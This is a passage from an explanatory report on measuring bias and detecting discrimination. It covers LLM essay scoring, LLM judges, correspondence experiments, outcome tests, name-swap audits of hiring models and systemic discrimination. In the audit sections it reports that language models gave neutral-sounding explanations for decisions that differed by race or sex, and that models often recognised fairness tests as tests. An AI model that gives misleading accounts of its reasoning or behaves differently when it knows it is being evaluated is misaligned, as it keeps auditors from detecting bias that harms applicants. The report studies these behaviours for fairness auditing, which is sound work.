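| Content | Do they cover all relevant parts of the construct? | No, since untreated illness may cost nothing |
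| Convergent | Do they agree with other measures of the construct? | Only partly, since equally ill groups have different costs |
| Discriminant | Do they also reflect things they shouldn't? | Yes, including access to doctors |
| Predictive | Do they predict things related to the construct? | They predict future spending, but this may not reflect future health |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what is already known about the construct? | Not if they imply that people without access to care need less of it |
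| Consequential | What happens when people use them? | People who already receive more care can get priority for extra help |

This kind of argument could have raised doubts about cost as a measure of illness before anyone compared it with medical records. It would not have shown how large the bias was, and reasonable people may disagree about some of the answers. The answers can also differ by group. Cost might track illness well in the whole population but poorly among people who rarely see a doctor, so a strong overall correlation doesn't show that the measure works for every group.

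### Language models as measuring instruments

A large language model that marks an essay is also measuring something unobservable, the quality of the writing. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) tested whether a model's marks mean the same thing for writers with different first languages. Gayed trained a version of Google's Gemma 3 model on 480 human-marked essays, then used it to mark 12,100 other essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. These included 1,100 essays from each of 11 language groups, and human raters had already placed them in a low, medium or high band.

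The model agreed with the human band for 78% of the essays, but within every band it gave higher marks to speakers of European languages than to speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean. On a scale of 0 to 5, the European group's average lead was widest among medium-band essays, at 0.33 points, compared with 0.30 among high-band essays and 0.21 among low-band ones. Of the essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model put 52% of those by speakers of European languages in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by speakers of the East Asian languages.

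The table shows six of the 11 groups. The "offset" is how many standard deviations the model's marks for a group were above or below the average for essays in the same band.

| First language | Essays that human raters placed in the high band | Offset in the model's marks | High-band essays that the model also placed there |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 85.6% |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 79.3% |
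| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 75.1% |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 74.4% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 57.5% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 51.6% |

Gayed rules out the explanation that the model favoured the groups it had seen most often in training. The training data included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, but the offsets for these groups went in opposite directions. Two explanations remain. The model may penalise features of East Asian writers' English that have little to do with quality, or the three bands may be so broad that German speakers' essays in the high band really are better on average than Japanese speakers' essays in the same band.

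The table gives some support to the second explanation. Groups with a larger share of essays in the human raters' high band tend to have higher offsets, with a rank correlation of about 0.96 across all 11 groups. An unbiased model could produce this pattern, because a group with stronger writers overall will usually have stronger writers within each broad band. The pattern doesn't rule out bias, though, since the human raters and the model might penalise the same features. The original human marks, which are finer than the three bands but not public, would allow a closer comparison. Detecting a bias that the human raters shared would require an independent measure of writing quality.

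*Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) examined whether a model can infer a writer's demographics from an essay. When OpenAI's GPT-4o guessed, it identified the writer's gender correctly 86% to 96% of the time, and whether the writer was a native speaker 75% to 87% of the time. On some sets of essays, its marking errors for non-native speakers were larger when it had correctly identified them as non-native. This doesn't show that the guess caused the larger errors, because essays with more obvious signs of a foreign language may be both easier to identify and harder to mark accurately. Changing only the writer's name would instead test whether the model treats identical essays differently.

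Researchers also use language models to score the output of other models. They usually defend this practice by showing that the scores correlate with human ratings, which is evidence of convergent validity. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that this evidence is weak because the human ratings may themselves be poor measures. They examined studies that used SummEval, a popular collection of summaries with human ratings. The original raters judged fluency on a scale from 1 to 5 while comparing five summaries at a time. Later studies gave models different definitions of fluency, or different scales, from 1–3 to 1–100, and compared the results with the original ratings.

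Some researchers have begun to apply psychometric models to these automated judges. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses one in which the log odds of a judge giving a summary a score of c + 1 instead of c are

θ − ρ − δ − τ_c.

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the judge, δ is the difficulty of getting a high score on the aspect being judged, such as fluency, and τ_c is the difficulty of moving up from a score of c. In this model, some judges can be more severe than others, but each judge is equally severe with every summary. Extending the model so that a judge's severity can depend on a summary's dialect, for example, would reveal a judge that is unusually harsh on one dialect. But if all the judges were equally harsh on that dialect, the model would estimate a lower θ for summaries written in it, just as a test whose questions are all biased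 against one group makes that group appear less able.

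## How is discrimination in a decision rule detected?

To find direct discrimination, an investigator compares how a decision rule treats people from different groups whose records are otherwise the same. One way is to make up applications that differ only in signs of group membership. When that is impossible, the investigator must look for comparable people in data on past decisions, and the usual methods for this can falsely indicate discrimination or miss it.

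### Made-up applicants

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send fictitious applications to employers, landlords or other decision-makers and vary the signs of group membership, usually the name. They assign the names at random, so applications with one kind of name are on average as good as the rest. Any difference in replies beyond chance must come from how the decision-makers respond to the names.

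Suppose an investigator sent the training programme fictitious applications that all included a pass on the entrance test. The programme would admit all of them in cases 1 and 3, but in case 2 it would refuse 20% of those from group B. The experiment would identify the unequal rule, but it couldn't distinguish case 1 from case 3, and neither could any other comparison of equal records.

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Most jobs received eight applications, in pairs sent a day or two apart so that employers would be less likely to notice. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The researchers also assigned sex, age, education and work history at random.

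Within 30 days, employers contacted about 25% of the applicants with white names and 23% of those with Black names. The estimated gap was 2.1 percentage points, but it varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, of which only about one should be a false positive.

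On average, men and women were equally likely to hear back, but the gap between them had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out in the average.

A name may suggest social class as well as race. To check this, the researchers compared different names within each combination of race and sex, and found no significant differences in contact rates. This suggests that employers mostly took the names as signs of race and sex. The experiment doesn't show employers' motives, because the gap in contacts would look the same whether they disliked Black applicants or assumed that they would be less productive.

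Holding everything in the fictitious applications fixed except the name makes the comparison fair, but limits what it can detect. Real applicants from one group may have weaker files because a test underrated them or earlier employers turned them away, and the experiment doesn't measure that disadvantage. It would also find no discrimination by an employer who ignores names but rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. Kline and colleagues add that such experiments can miss bias at later stages of hiring, or against applicants whose qualifications differ from those of the fictitious ones.

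### Decision rates and success rates

Fictitious applications are little help in studying police searches, where officers decide face to face, so researchers use records of real decisions. A benchmark test compares how often each group gets a favourable decision, usually after adjusting for relevant differences such as income. An outcome test compares how often each group's favourable decisions turn out well. The economist Gary Becker, who proposed the outcome test, reasoned that if a bank lends to members of group B only when they are exceptionally creditworthy, B's borrowers should repay more often than A's.

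The outcome test doesn't require knowing everything the bank knew about its applicants. Its weakness, called infra-marginality, is that Becker's reasoning applies to the borrowers who only just qualified, while the repayment rate is an average over all borrowers, including those far above the cut-off.

*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance of repaying a loan, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. A bank lends to everyone with at least a 90% chance, regardless of race. White borrowers then repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99% of the time, so the outcome test wrongly suggests that the bank held Black applicants to a higher standard.

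The outcome test can also miss a double standard. Suppose half of group A have a 99% chance of repaying and the other half have a 60% chance. In group B, half have a 75% chance and half have a 60% chance. If the bank lends to everyone in A but only to people in B with at least a 70% chance, the repayment rates are 79.5% in A and 75% in B. The test suggests that the bank favoured B, although it refused people in B who were as likely to repay as some borrowers it accepted from A.

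The training programme gives similarly misleading results if "success" means that an admitted applicant is really qualified.

| | Admitted, A and B | Qualified among those admitted, A and B | What the outcome test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | 50% and 40% | 90% and 87.5% | A lower standard for B |
| Case 2: unequal rule | 50% and 40% | 90% and 90% | The same standard for both |
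| Case 3: real difference | 50% and 40% | 90% and 84.4% | A lower standard for B |

An unadjusted benchmark test suggests discrimination against B in all three cases. Only case 2 involves direct discrimination, and the outcome test fails to detect it because the programme turned away B's applicants at random instead of holding them to a higher standard.

### Requiring both tests to agree

In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) propose using the two tests together. Their robust outcome test indicates discrimination against a group only if the group receives favourable decisions less often and those decisions succeed more often. If a bank approves B's applicants less often but B's borrowers repay more often, the test indicates that the bank held B to a higher standard.

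They prove that this conclusion is correct under one main assumption about risk, meaning each person's chance of repaying given everything the lender knows. The assumption is that as this chance rises from 0% to 100%, the share of people with that chance who belong to group B either keeps rising or keeps falling. The proof also assumes that the lender has a cut-off for each group and approves everyone above it, though a more general version allows less consistent lenders.

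Under the assumption, one group is stronger than the other, meaning that at any shared cut-off the lender would approve at least as large a share of that group and its borrowers would repay at least as often. Now suppose the lender does not hold B to a higher standard, so B's cut-off is the same as A's or lower.

- If B is the stronger group, a shared cut-off would give it at least as high an approval rate as A. Lowering B's cut-off can only raise that rate, so B can't have the lower approval rate.
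- If B is the weaker group, a shared cut-off would give it a repayment rate no higher than A's. Lowering B's cut-off adds riskier borrowers, so B can't have the higher repayment rate.

Either way, B can have both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate only if its cut-off is higher. At least one of the two tests must therefore be right, although the investigator may not know which.

The assumption can fail when a lender finds it much easier to tell good risks from bad in one group. Gaebler and Goel's 2024 preprint, *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, gives an example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 50% of one group, who repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the other, who repay 67% of the time. Both tests point to discrimination against the second group, though the lender applies the same cut-off to both groups.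 The second group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so fewer of its members qualify, but those who do are more likely to repay.

To see how often this might happen, the researchers estimated risk in data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. The assumption held approximately in all four. They then simulated decisions with different cut-offs for Black and white people. When the robust test found discrimination, it almost always correctly identified the group being discriminated against. The risk estimates were rough because the data lacked some information the decision-makers had.

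Gaebler and Goel applied the test to 2.8 million stops that 56 California police agencies made in 2022. Being searched on weaker evidence is a disadvantage, so the test indicates discrimination when officers search a group more often but find drugs, weapons or other contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people at 33 agencies and against Hispanic people at 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test suggested that officers at about a third of the agencies had searched white people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most earlier research on American policing.

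The California data were too incomplete to check the assumption directly, so the finding depends on the assumption holding there, as it roughly did in other police data. The test also covers only the decision to search someone, not the decision to stop them, and it doesn't measure how large the difference in standards was. An inconclusive result doesn't rule out discrimination by an agency, because the test often misses moderate discrimination when the groups' underlying rates are far apart. The test is inconclusive in cases 1, 2 and 3 of the training programme, including case 2, where the success rates are equal.

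### When the records are biased

A positive result on the robust test shows a double standard relative to people's real chances, but the cause may be the measurement rather than the decision rule. Gaebler and Goel describe a bank that applies one cut-off to everyone, using estimates that consistently understate one group's chance of repaying. Members of that group need a better real chance of repaying than others to get a loan, which counts as discrimination under the test. In the terms used here, the bank's rule treats equal records equally, and the structural bias is in the estimates. Distinguishing this from direct discrimination requires examining the estimates and the rule separately.

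Both forms of the outcome test also depend on an accurate record of success. Suppose that an employer hires 30% of A's applicants and 20% of B's, and that 80% of A's recruits and 88% of B's do the job well. With accurate records, the robust test would correctly find that the employer held B to a higher standard. But if supervisors give poor ratings to one in eight of B's good workers, B's recorded success rate falls to 77%. The ordinary outcome test then wrongly suggests that the employer favoured B, and the robust test is inconclusive. If supervisors underrated A's workers instead, they could make it look as if the employer discriminated against B even if it had not.

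Gaebler and Goel think that the California police probably recorded contraband accurately, which is harder to assume of performance reviews or arrests.

### Controlling for too little or too much

Benchmark tests usually adjust for differences between groups with a regression, which estimates the gap between members of different groups who are alike in the variables it includes. The result can depend heavily on the choice of variables.

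Leaving a relevant variable out of the analysis causes omitted-variable bias. For example, a bank may consider applicants' payment histories, which differ between groups but are missing from the investigator's data. The bank can then appear to discriminate even if it treats applicants with equal histories equally.

A regression used to detect discrimination has included-variable bias if it controls for something irrelevant to the purpose of the decision. Jung and colleagues illustrate this with the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 began to require a high school diploma for promotion. The requirement excluded most of its Black employees, and the US Supreme Court later found that it had little to do with doing the job well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of white employees and 20% of Black employees have diplomas, and that the company promotes half of the diploma holders in each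 group. It then promotes 30% of white employees and 10% of Black employees. A regression that controls for diplomas finds no gap, because it compares only employees with the same diploma status.

That answer is right if the question is whether the company discriminates directly in the sense used here, because it treats people with the same diploma status alike. But a diploma is a poor proxy for ability to do the job, and controlling for it hides the harm done by requiring one. It can also hide intent, since a company might adopt a pointless requirement in order to exclude a group. Gaebler and Goel give a similar example, in which police search people on weaker evidence in neighbourhoods with many minority residents. A comparison within each neighbourhood would find no discrimination.

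Jung and colleagues propose comparing people with the same risk instead of people who match on every variable. They tested the idea on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they suspect of carrying a weapon, so the relevant risk is the chance that a frisk would find one.

Officers frisked 57% of the Black pedestrians they stopped and 44% of the white ones, which makes the odds of a frisk about 1.7 times as high for Black pedestrians. With controls for everything that officers had recorded before the frisk, the ratio fell to about 1.2. To find out how much of the difference the risk justified, the researchers

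1. trained a model on people whom officers had frisked, to estimate everyone's chance of carrying a weapon,
2. compared how often officers frisked people of different races with the same estimated chance, and
3. calculated how far an unrecorded clue, such as a suspicious answer, could change the result.

An estimated 2.7% of the white pedestrians and 1.5% of the Black pedestrians whom officers stopped had weapons. The racial gap was substantially larger among people with equal risk than in the regression with all the controls, and this larger gap seemed to remain even after allowing for a good deal of unrecorded information.

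A simulation shows why the two methods disagree. In the simulated stops, the chance of a frisk depended on the recorded circumstances but not on race. The regression with all the controls correctly found almost no effect of race. Yet Black pedestrians had 1.6 times the odds of being frisked of white pedestrians who posed the same risk, because the simulated officers responded to circumstances that were poor signs of a weapon.

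### Testing an automated rule

Investigators can test an automated rule much more thoroughly than a human one. An employer who received the same application twice under different names would notice, so Kline and colleagues had to vary the rest of each file and compare averages. With a computer program, investigators can submit one file thousands of times, changing only the name, and see which individual decisions change.

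Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, tested eight language models for discrimination using 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas, which included interview transcripts. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes, and asked the models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally also rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white candidates, though the racial differences varied more between models.

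An automated rule can respond to group membership in ways that a name swap doesn't reveal. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and sex from the real applications, models could still infer both accurately. Removing these signs also barely changed the groups' relative selection rates, although those rates may partly reflect real differences between the applicants.

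In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed applicants' names and instead added membership of a college alumni network. The colleges were either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly white. This was enough to produce racial gaps in the models' decisions. A college can also indicate things other than race, such as prestige, but the gaps shrank when the researchers neutralised the models' internal representations of race. This required access to the models' internal calculations, which has no equivalent for a human recruiter.

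Asking a model to explain its decisions is less useful. In the same experiments, models gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that differed by race or sex, so their written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

A name-swap test also doesn't show what caused any gap it finds. Even a model trained on accurate outcomes may use a name as a clue to ability if the groups differ on average.

### Why audits of language models disagree

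Researchers have run many name-swap experiments on language models, with conflicting results. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that models used to retrieve résumés disadvantaged Black men in up to 100% of cases. Many later experiments with chatbots found the reverse or no gap.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models whether to call applicants for a first interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name, and nearly all of the models also assessed pairs that differed by sex. The table gives the gaps for five of the models. A positive number means the model favoured white applicants or men, and a negative number means it favoured Black applicants or women.

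| Model | White minus Black, percentage points | Men minus women, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had almost the same racial gap as the human employers that Kline and colleagues studied. All 13 later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well first reversed the bias and then reduced it. They didn't test this explanation, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

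The age of the model can't be the whole explanation, because experiments on GPT-3.5 alone have produced conflicting results. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured white applicants and men, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it favoured minority applicants and women. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) describes a third result. Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 scored Black women 0.38 points higher than white men, white women 0.22 points higher and Black men 0.30 points lower. If an employer interviewed everyone who scored at least 80, Black women's chances of an interview would be 1.7 percentage points higher than white men's, and Black men's 1.4 points lower.

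The three experiments gave GPT-3.5 different tasks and may also have used different versions of it. One asked for a yes or no on a short profile, another for a rating of a teacher after a written summary, and the third for a score out of 100. An earlier study by Nghiem and colleagues found that models could favour a group when comparing job candidates and penalise the same group when setting salaries.

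The amount of context in the prompt also affects whether bias appears. Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions by models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after instructing them not to discriminate. They found little bias with simple prompts. When they added a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12% appeared in interview rates, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

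Researchers also signal group membership in different ways, and the choice can affect the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which the size and even the direction of the bias depended on which signal the researchers used. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), five models favoured women when assessing Japanese-style résumés, and nearly all of the advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the name. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026) found in *Fragile preferences* that models favoured some names over others even after controlling for the group that the names suggested, so researchers who use only a few names per group could mistake this for group bias.

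When a model compares several candidates at once, their order can affect its choice more than their group does. Yin and colleagues asked three models to choose the stronger of two similar résumés. The models tended to pick the first when both were strong and the second when both were weaker. This effect was usually larger than the effect of gender, and it sometimes led a model to choose a candidate it otherwise ranked lower. An experiment that listed one group first more often would therefore confuse the effect of order with the effect of group.

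An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tried to isolate this effect of the task and tested whether it also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings.

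None of the researchers' 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The largest possible bias in hiring was an advantage of about 0.05 points for Black names on a scale from 1 to 5. To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial disparities to some rankings. The method reliably detected the larger disparities, but not ones as small as those in dispute. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty in hiring rankings as large as the one in the earlier study, but they could not rule out one that large in lending or triage.

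Being listed first raised candidates about 0.11 places in the rankings, at least as much as any group gained. Given four identical applications under names suggesting different races, models ranked all four equally every time. When asked openly what the request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked applications equally when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a preference. But such a test doesn't show how models rank candidates who differ in quality. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on rankings in which the applications varied in quality and each race appeared equally often at every level. Few models described these requests as tests.

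In one part of the study, Black applicants seemed to lose 0.32 points when the instructions were reworded, but the applications that happened to carry Black names were weaker. Comparing the same applications reduced the difference to 0.01. Correspondence experiments are meant to prevent this mistake of attributing differences between applications to race.

Vohra and Ravikiran used newer models than Karvonen and Marks did, but their prompts were minimal, so their result doesn't show how the same models would treat applicants if an employer added a company description and told them to be highly selective. To find out, an employer would have to run the test with its own instructions and a realistic set of applications.

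## What if the measurement reflects someone's earlier decision?

A correspondence experiment holds the contents of an application fixed, so it can't detect discrimination that shaped those contents earlier. Suppose a manager gives women lower performance ratings than men for the same work, and the company then promotes everyone with a rating of at least 4 out of 5. The manager discriminates directly. The company applies the same cutoff to everyone, but its promotion decisions are structurally biased against women because the manager's ratings understate their performance.

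In *Systemic Discrimination*, the economists Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) define systemic discrimination as the contribution that discrimination in other decisions makes to a disparity in the decision under study, and they develop a way to measure it. Kline and colleagues also used the phrase in the title of their paper on an experiment with fictitious job applications, but Bohren and colleagues point out that the experiment measured direct discrimination.

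### Dividing a disparity between stages

Total discrimination, in their terms, is the gap in average treatment between equally qualified people from two groups. Part of it is direct, because the final decision-maker treats people with the same record differently depending on their group. The rest is systemic, because equally qualified people from the two groups reach the decision-maker with different records.

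To separate the parts, let m(g, r) be the average treatment that equally qualified people would get if they had the records of group g and the decision-maker used the rule for group r. What actually happens is m(A, A) for group A and m(B, B) for group B. Then

total = m(A, A) − m(B, B)

direct = m(A, A) − m(A, B)

systemic = m(A, B) − m(B, B)

and the direct and systemic parts add up to the total.

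This example combines cases 1 and 2 of the training programme. An examiner marks the entrance test and is harsher on group B, so 90% of A's qualified applicants pass but only 70% of B's do. The programme then admits everyone from A who passed but only 80% of those from B. It therefore admits 90% of A's qualified applicants and 56% of B's, a total gap of 34 percentage points. If it had applied B's rule to A as well, it would have admitted 72% of A's qualified applicants. So 18 points of the gap (90 − 72) are direct discrimination by the programme, and the other 16 (72 − 56) are systemic.

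One could equally apply A's rule to B. The programme would then admit 70% of B's qualified applicants, which makes 14 points direct and 20 systemic. The two answers differ because the programme can't turn away someone whom the examiner has already failed. Bohren and colleagues suggest averaging them, which gives 16 points direct and 18 systemic here.

### Who counts as equally qualified?

These results depend on what "equally qualified" means. The table gives the admissions gap in percentage points for the three original cases under different standards.

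| | Among applicants who passed the test | Among applicants who are really qualified | Among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: faulty test | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Case 2: unequal rule | 20 | 18 | 10 |
| Case 3: real difference | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A researcher who compares people with the same test result takes the test as given and can find only direct discrimination. If the researcher instead compares all applicants, the whole gap counts as discrimination, even in case 3. This makes sense only if one assumes that the groups were equal before any of the decisions under study (WAE).

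Bohren and colleagues imagine three economists who study the same doctors and disagree. A nurse records each patient's medical history, and a doctor then decides whether to recommend bowel cancer screening.

- One economist gives Black and white patients identical files and scripts, and finds that the doctor recommends screening slightly less often for white patients.
- Another gives patients identical histories to tell the nurse. White patients now get slightly more recommendations, because nurses describe their histories in more serious terms.
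- A third compares patients with the same true cancer status and finds a large gap in favour of white patients. Black patients less often know whether their parents had cancer, since their families have had less contact with doctors.

All three can be right, because they take different parts of the process as given. The doctor in the example seems to know about the nurses' habits and partly corrects for them, which is why the first economist finds discrimination against white patients.

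Bohren and colleagues think the best standard depends on what it's used for. For instance, a hospital that wants to retrain its nurses needs the comparison that starts before the nurse's interview, while someone studying the doctor's own prejudice needs the one with identical files.

### Misleading records and lost opportunities

Systemic discrimination can be informational or technological. It is informational if people who would do the job equally well have different records. The unfair performance ratings are an example, and a promotion committee that knew how unfair they were could correct them. Correction is harder when one group's records are less informative, for example because its members have had few chances to borrow and so have little repayment history. A lender can't adjust for what that missing history would have contained, so it has to collect better information.

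An experiment in the October 2024 manuscript of *Systemic Discrimination* shows how an earlier decision can leave people with uninformative records. Recruiters chose between pairs of workers, and hiring managers saw a worker's test score only if a recruiter had chosen that worker. The recruiters chose men 28 percentage points more often than women, although the men and women had performed equally well. Among highly qualified workers, the managers hired men 24 points more often than women. About 15 of those points were direct discrimination by the managers, and 9 were systemic, because the managers more often lacked scores for highly qualified women. A missing score may help someone who scored poorly, but the systemic part among less qualified workers was −4 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

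Technological systemic discrimination changes how well people can do the job. If employers deny one group training, its members may really be less productive later, and an accurate test will record that. This is historical bias that can be traced to particular decisions. It counts as discrimination if "equally qualified" refers to people's abilities before employers decided whom to train, but not if it refers to their abilities now.

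Merely expecting discrimination can have a similar effect. In an experiment from a December 2023 draft, Bohren and colleagues had participants choose how much effort to put in for two companies, one of which paid some of them less for the same effort. Those who expected lower pay put in less effort, so they also earned less from the other company, which paid everyone by the same rule.

### The iterated audit

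To measure systemic discrimination, an experiment has to let applicants' records differ in the ways earlier discrimination would cause. Bohren and colleagues propose an iterated audit, in which the researcher measures discrimination at the earlier stage, works out how it changes people's records, and measures how later decision-makers respond to those records. Separate experiments at each stage wouldn't show how earlier discrimination affects later decisions. A small gap in access to internships could matter greatly if employers hire only former interns, and a large one might not matter if employers ignore internships or allow for the gap.

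In one of the published paper's two field experiments, Bohren and colleagues studied how missing out on a first job affects the next application. They sent about 1,000 fictitious applications to large American car-parts and car-sales companies, varying the applicant's name and whether the applicant had held a similar job before. The table shows how many applications led to a call from the employer. All figures here come from the October 2024 manuscript.

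| | White names | Black names | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 |

Experience helped Black applicants more, but they were also less likely to get the first job that would provide it. (The sample was small for comparing the two gaps, and the difference between them is only marginally significant.)

How much this affects the next round of hiring depends on the number of local jobs. The researchers surveyed 107 hiring managers, who reported that about 55% of calls to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. As a rough illustration, suppose that applicants apply for every opening and that each application succeeds or fails independently. With one opening, 14% of white applicants and 7% of Black applicants would get a job. With eight, the median in the places studied, the figures would be 70% and 45%. With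 40, nearly everyone in both groups would get a job. The gap in experience is therefore largest where jobs are neither very scarce nor plentiful.

Bohren and colleagues estimate that, at the median number of openings, systemic discrimination made up nearly half of total discrimination in the second round. An ordinary correspondence experiment with experienced applicants would have missed this part. But the estimate relies on managers' answers and on assumptions about how people look for work, because nobody followed real applicants from one job to the next. The result also may not apply to other employers, because the researchers chose these companies for the especially large racial gaps that Kline and colleagues had found there.

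The other field experiment concerned recommendation letters for jobs in science and engineering. ChatGPT wrote letters for men and women with identical résumés, and 296 hiring managers each rated four candidates. Some managers saw a letter written for a man in which the researchers had changed only the name and pronouns to a woman's. The table gives the disadvantage to women as a percentage of a standard deviation.

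| Comparison | Part measured | Likelihood of hiring | Expected wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Total | 28.6% | 31.4% |
| Man and woman, both with a man's letter | Direct | Small, not significant | Small, not significant |
| Woman with a man's letter, woman with a woman's letter | Systemic | 26.6% | 42.7% |

Nearly all the discrimination came from the letters. For wages, the systemic part of the discrimination is larger than the total because managers offered women slightly more than men when the letters were the same. It isn't clear which wording mattered, since standard measures of how much a letter stressed ability, leadership or independence explained almost none of the gap.

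The researchers first generated a letter for each of four candidates, checked that these letters contained the gender differences found in earlier studies, and asked ChatGPT for more in the same style. The experiment therefore measures how managers respond to such differences, not how often human referees produce them. *How Tinted Are Your Glasses?* (Hochleitner, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that referees do produce them. It examined real letters for economists seeking academic jobs and found that women received fewer letters stressing ability and more stressing hard work.

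The December 2023 draft by Bohren and colleagues contains a different experiment, which tested whether it helps for hiring managers to know about earlier discrimination. The experiment's public registration, *Systemic Discrimination Iterated Audit* (Imas, 2023), lists 208 managers who rated four résumés each. Some résumés with Black names had the weaker work history that one would expect after discrimination in earlier hiring. Bohren and colleagues told the managers about this discrimination and how it had affected the résumés, but the managers still rated those applicants lower. The draft reports total discrimination of about 20% of a standard deviation, almost all of it systemic.

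A laboratory experiment in the same draft had a similar result. Participants who knew exactly how a performance score was biased, and could earn money by correcting it, removed only some of the bias. A second group, who saw the first group's assessments instead of the scores, made no significant correction.

### Two decisions about foster care

Researchers can't usually send fictitious cases through a public agency, but some agencies assign real cases almost at random. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, used this kind of assignment to study child protection in Michigan. When someone calls a hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. If it should, an investigator visits the family and decides whether the child should go into foster care. Screeners take calls in turn, and most local offices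 rotate cases among their investigators.

Baron and colleagues compared Black and white children with the same risk, defined as whether a child would face another investigation within six months if they stayed at home. Nobody can observe this outcome for children in foster care. But some screeners handle calls that almost never lead to foster care, so nearly all the children in those calls stay at home. Because these calls are a roughly random selection of all calls, the rate of new investigations among these children is a good estimate of the rate if every child stayed at home.

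Screeners ordered an investigation 5 percentage points more often for Black children than for white children with the same risk. Investigators then chose foster care 1.7 points more often for the Black children they investigated than for the white children. Overall, Black children were 1.1 points, or 55%, more likely to enter foster care. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of this gap, depending on the order of the decomposition.

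Screeners contribute little to the final gap because most investigations don't lead to foster care. Among high-risk children, those who would face another investigation, screeners sent Black children to investigators at a rate 3.8 points higher than white children. Investigators placed 7.6% of the high-risk white children they investigated, so the screening gap adds only 3.8 × 0.076, or about 0.3 points. Investigators placed high-risk Black children at a rate 5.8 points higher than high-risk white children. This gap applied to the roughly 63% of high-risk Black children who reached them, which adds about 3.7 points. Together these make up the gap between the 8.5% of high-risk Black children and the 4.5% of high-risk white children who entered foster care.

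Among low-risk children, the final gap was small and not statistically significant, which makes it harder to say which group the disparity harms. Earlier research in Michigan found that foster care improved schooling and reduced later crime for children whose cases investigators might have decided either way. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that the agency may be leaving too many high-risk white children at home rather than removing too many Black children.

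Baron and colleagues' measure of risk also depends on earlier decisions, because a new investigation happens only if someone reports the family and a screener acts on the report. If doctors and teachers report Black families more readily, Black children's measured risk is too high, and the study would understate the disparity. Baron and colleagues accept this because they want to isolate what the agency could change, and the agency doesn't control who calls the hotline.

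A child's race can also be recorded incorrectly. In a follow-up, *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* (2024), Baron and colleagues found that investigators recorded a different race from the one families reported for 8% to 9% of Black and white children. These errors hid about 24% of the disparity in foster care decisions.

### Arrests and the police patrols behind them

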